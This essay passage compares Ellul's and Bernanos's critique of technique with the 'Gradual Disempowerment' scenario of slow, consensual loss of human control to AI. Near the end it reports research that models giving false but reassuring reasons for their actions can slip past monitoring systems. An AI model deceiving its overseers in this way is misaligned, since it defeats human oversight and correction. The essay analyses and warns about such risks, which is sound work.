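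This scenario is consistent with nearly all the premises of someone who argues for focusing on present harms. The systems may do only what people ask, people consent at every step, and the loss of control is slow. Humans still lose control for good, so those premises do not support setting that danger aside.

Its argument is close to Ellul's case for the autonomy of technique, but it differs at each step.

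Ellul starts from the claim that efficiency becomes the only standard everyone accepts. Kulveit and colleagues need a much weaker premise, because competition can reward the efficient firm even if its owner, staff and customers all care about other things. Both argue that whoever declines the more effective method falls behind those who adopt it.

Ellul then argued that people repair the damage of one technique with another. Kulveit and colleagues give an example. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from the profits, nobody starves, but citizens depend on the state for everything, while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The policy moves the problem from the economy to politics. Charbonneau would have recognised the mechanism, but the example is uncomfortable for Ellul because the two men had supported a guaranteed income in 1935.

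Ellul concluded that nobody steers technique as a whole, and he thought this had been true for generations. Heystee, following him, argues that people cannot choose only the good parts of AI, just as they could not have had nuclear energy without first building the bomb. But the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before the first bomb, although it was part of the bomb project. Kulveit and colleagues think societies still serve people fairly well, so people still have something to lose. They suggest tracking measures such as the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome they describe.

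Ellul and *Gradual Disempowerment* differ most on what happens to people. In a passage Vandenbroeck quotes, Ellul wrote that technique no longer has to make man disappear, only to get him "to align himself with technique". Ellul's society needs well-adjusted clerks and technicians, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society that stops needing them. Mechanized workers can still strike, which gives them a check on the system that they would lose if their work were no longer needed.

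The older writers also see more clearly how machines can shape what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. They acknowledge in a footnote that culture shapes those wants, but they keep the measure. By that measure, a system serving Bernanos's children, who have learned to desire only what machines can give, would count as very well aligned.

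*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines *Gradual Disempowerment* together with a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh, and objects that such accounts leave out mechanisms they need and assume uninterrupted technical progress. The objection about mechanisms seems partly fair. Competition is a mechanism, but its strength varies a great deal, as it did for Ellul's techniques, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives no way to estimate whether voters and governments would push back hard enough. A forecast would need such an estimate. The argument about present harms requires only that slow, consensual dependence could plausibly end in a permanent loss of control, since its slowness would then be no reason to ignore that outcome.

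### The technocritics' best reply

A defender of the tradition can answer that both cases are about mechanized people. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the year's incidents had different causes, but that in all of them nobody was monitoring the tests. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said. Bernanos could easily have described an institution where everyone did a small task correctly and nobody watched the whole. In the catastrophe that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes, people hand over one job after another to AI because their competitors do.

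On this reply, a machine that acts becomes dangerous largely because people have already stopped acting. Even the system in a takeover scenario needs someone to give it a long-term objective and wide access to a company's computers. If hospitals, ministries and firms refused to let machines make decisions that no person could check, a system with a harmful goal would have far fewer means of pursuing it. Resisting the mechanization of people would then protect them from both dangers, and the critics could fairly claim to have found the common cause.

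This is a good argument, and it explains why people would give a machine so much access, which many takeover scenarios take for granted. But it explains how the danger arises better than it shows how to stop it, because careful people can run a dangerous test for good reasons. In the same article, the safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and thought it right to disclose the incident, although he too wanted purpose-built monitoring.

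Careful people can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model is harder to catch if it writes down false but reassuring reasons for its actions. They note that a monitoring system at Anthropic would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in an incident there, because the model's reasoning would have seemed to justify it. The same reasoning might reassure a supervisor who had kept all his independence of mind. He would need tools to check whether the reasons were true, and somebody has to do the technical work of building them.

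The reply also depends on how many people refuse. Even if most of a country kept its judgement, its crafts and its habit of prayer, a single laboratory elsewhere could release a system that affects everyone in that country. Ellul's ethic of non-power did not solve this problem either.

So the two dangers do share a cause, but the argument no longer supports choosing between them. Anyone who thinks habits of obedience and dependence make acting machines dangerous has a reason to take them seriously.

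### Did the tradition make the French sceptical?

A writer can support a conclusion without having persuaded anyone of it, and the record of these authors' readers is mixed.

Pièces et main d'œuvre offers the best French example of scepticism close to the tradition, since it publishes Mulet-Marquis and recommends Ellul and Charbonneau. But this does not show that Mulet-Marquis reached his view of takeover scenarios by reading either man.

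In 2020 the Presse régionale protestante applied Ellul's ideas to the ways AI disrupts how people live, work, consume and relate to each other. The article focuses on present harms, but that focus does not rule out other dangers. Even Heystee, who thinks technique is already out of control, ends by saying he does not mean to dismiss the fear of rogue AI and is willing to defer to specialists about how likely it is.

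A French case for present harms can also draw on quite different sources. In his introduction for La Fabrique, Irénée Regnauld cites the sociologist Antonio Casilli on the badly paid people who label data for AI systems. He also cites a forecast by the Shift Project, a French think tank, that European data centres will use between 165 and 200 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 97 in 2023. He does not base his concern with present harms on the idea that AI does not work, a line of criticism he thinks is no longer viable.

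Other readers have found support for fears of catastrophe in the same authors. One is Vandenbroeck, who takes seriously the 2023 letter's fear of losing control. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Through the Lens of Jacques Ellul* starts with the "nuclear man" of the Cold War, who lived under a threat of annihilation that he could not control. It takes the arms race as proof of Ellul's claim that technique escapes human government once people have developed it, then turns to the "digital man", who faces AI. Word on Fire thinks Bernanos diagnosed an intoxication with technology that could lead to "our utter destruction", and cites Winston Churchill in support.

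These readings are at least as faithful as the sceptical ones, because Charbonneau, Mounier and Ellul all took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The same books lead some readers to worry about catastrophe and others to dismiss it, so reading them can hardly be enough to make anyone a sceptic.

A campaigner who once feared an AI takeover and explains how Ellul or Bernanos changed his mind would be better evidence of influence. Without such evidence, it seems likelier that the tradition gave a vocabulary to people who already had grounds for complaint. The translators at the Paris counter-summit, for example, knew what publishers were paying them to correct machine translations, whether or not they had read *La Technique*.
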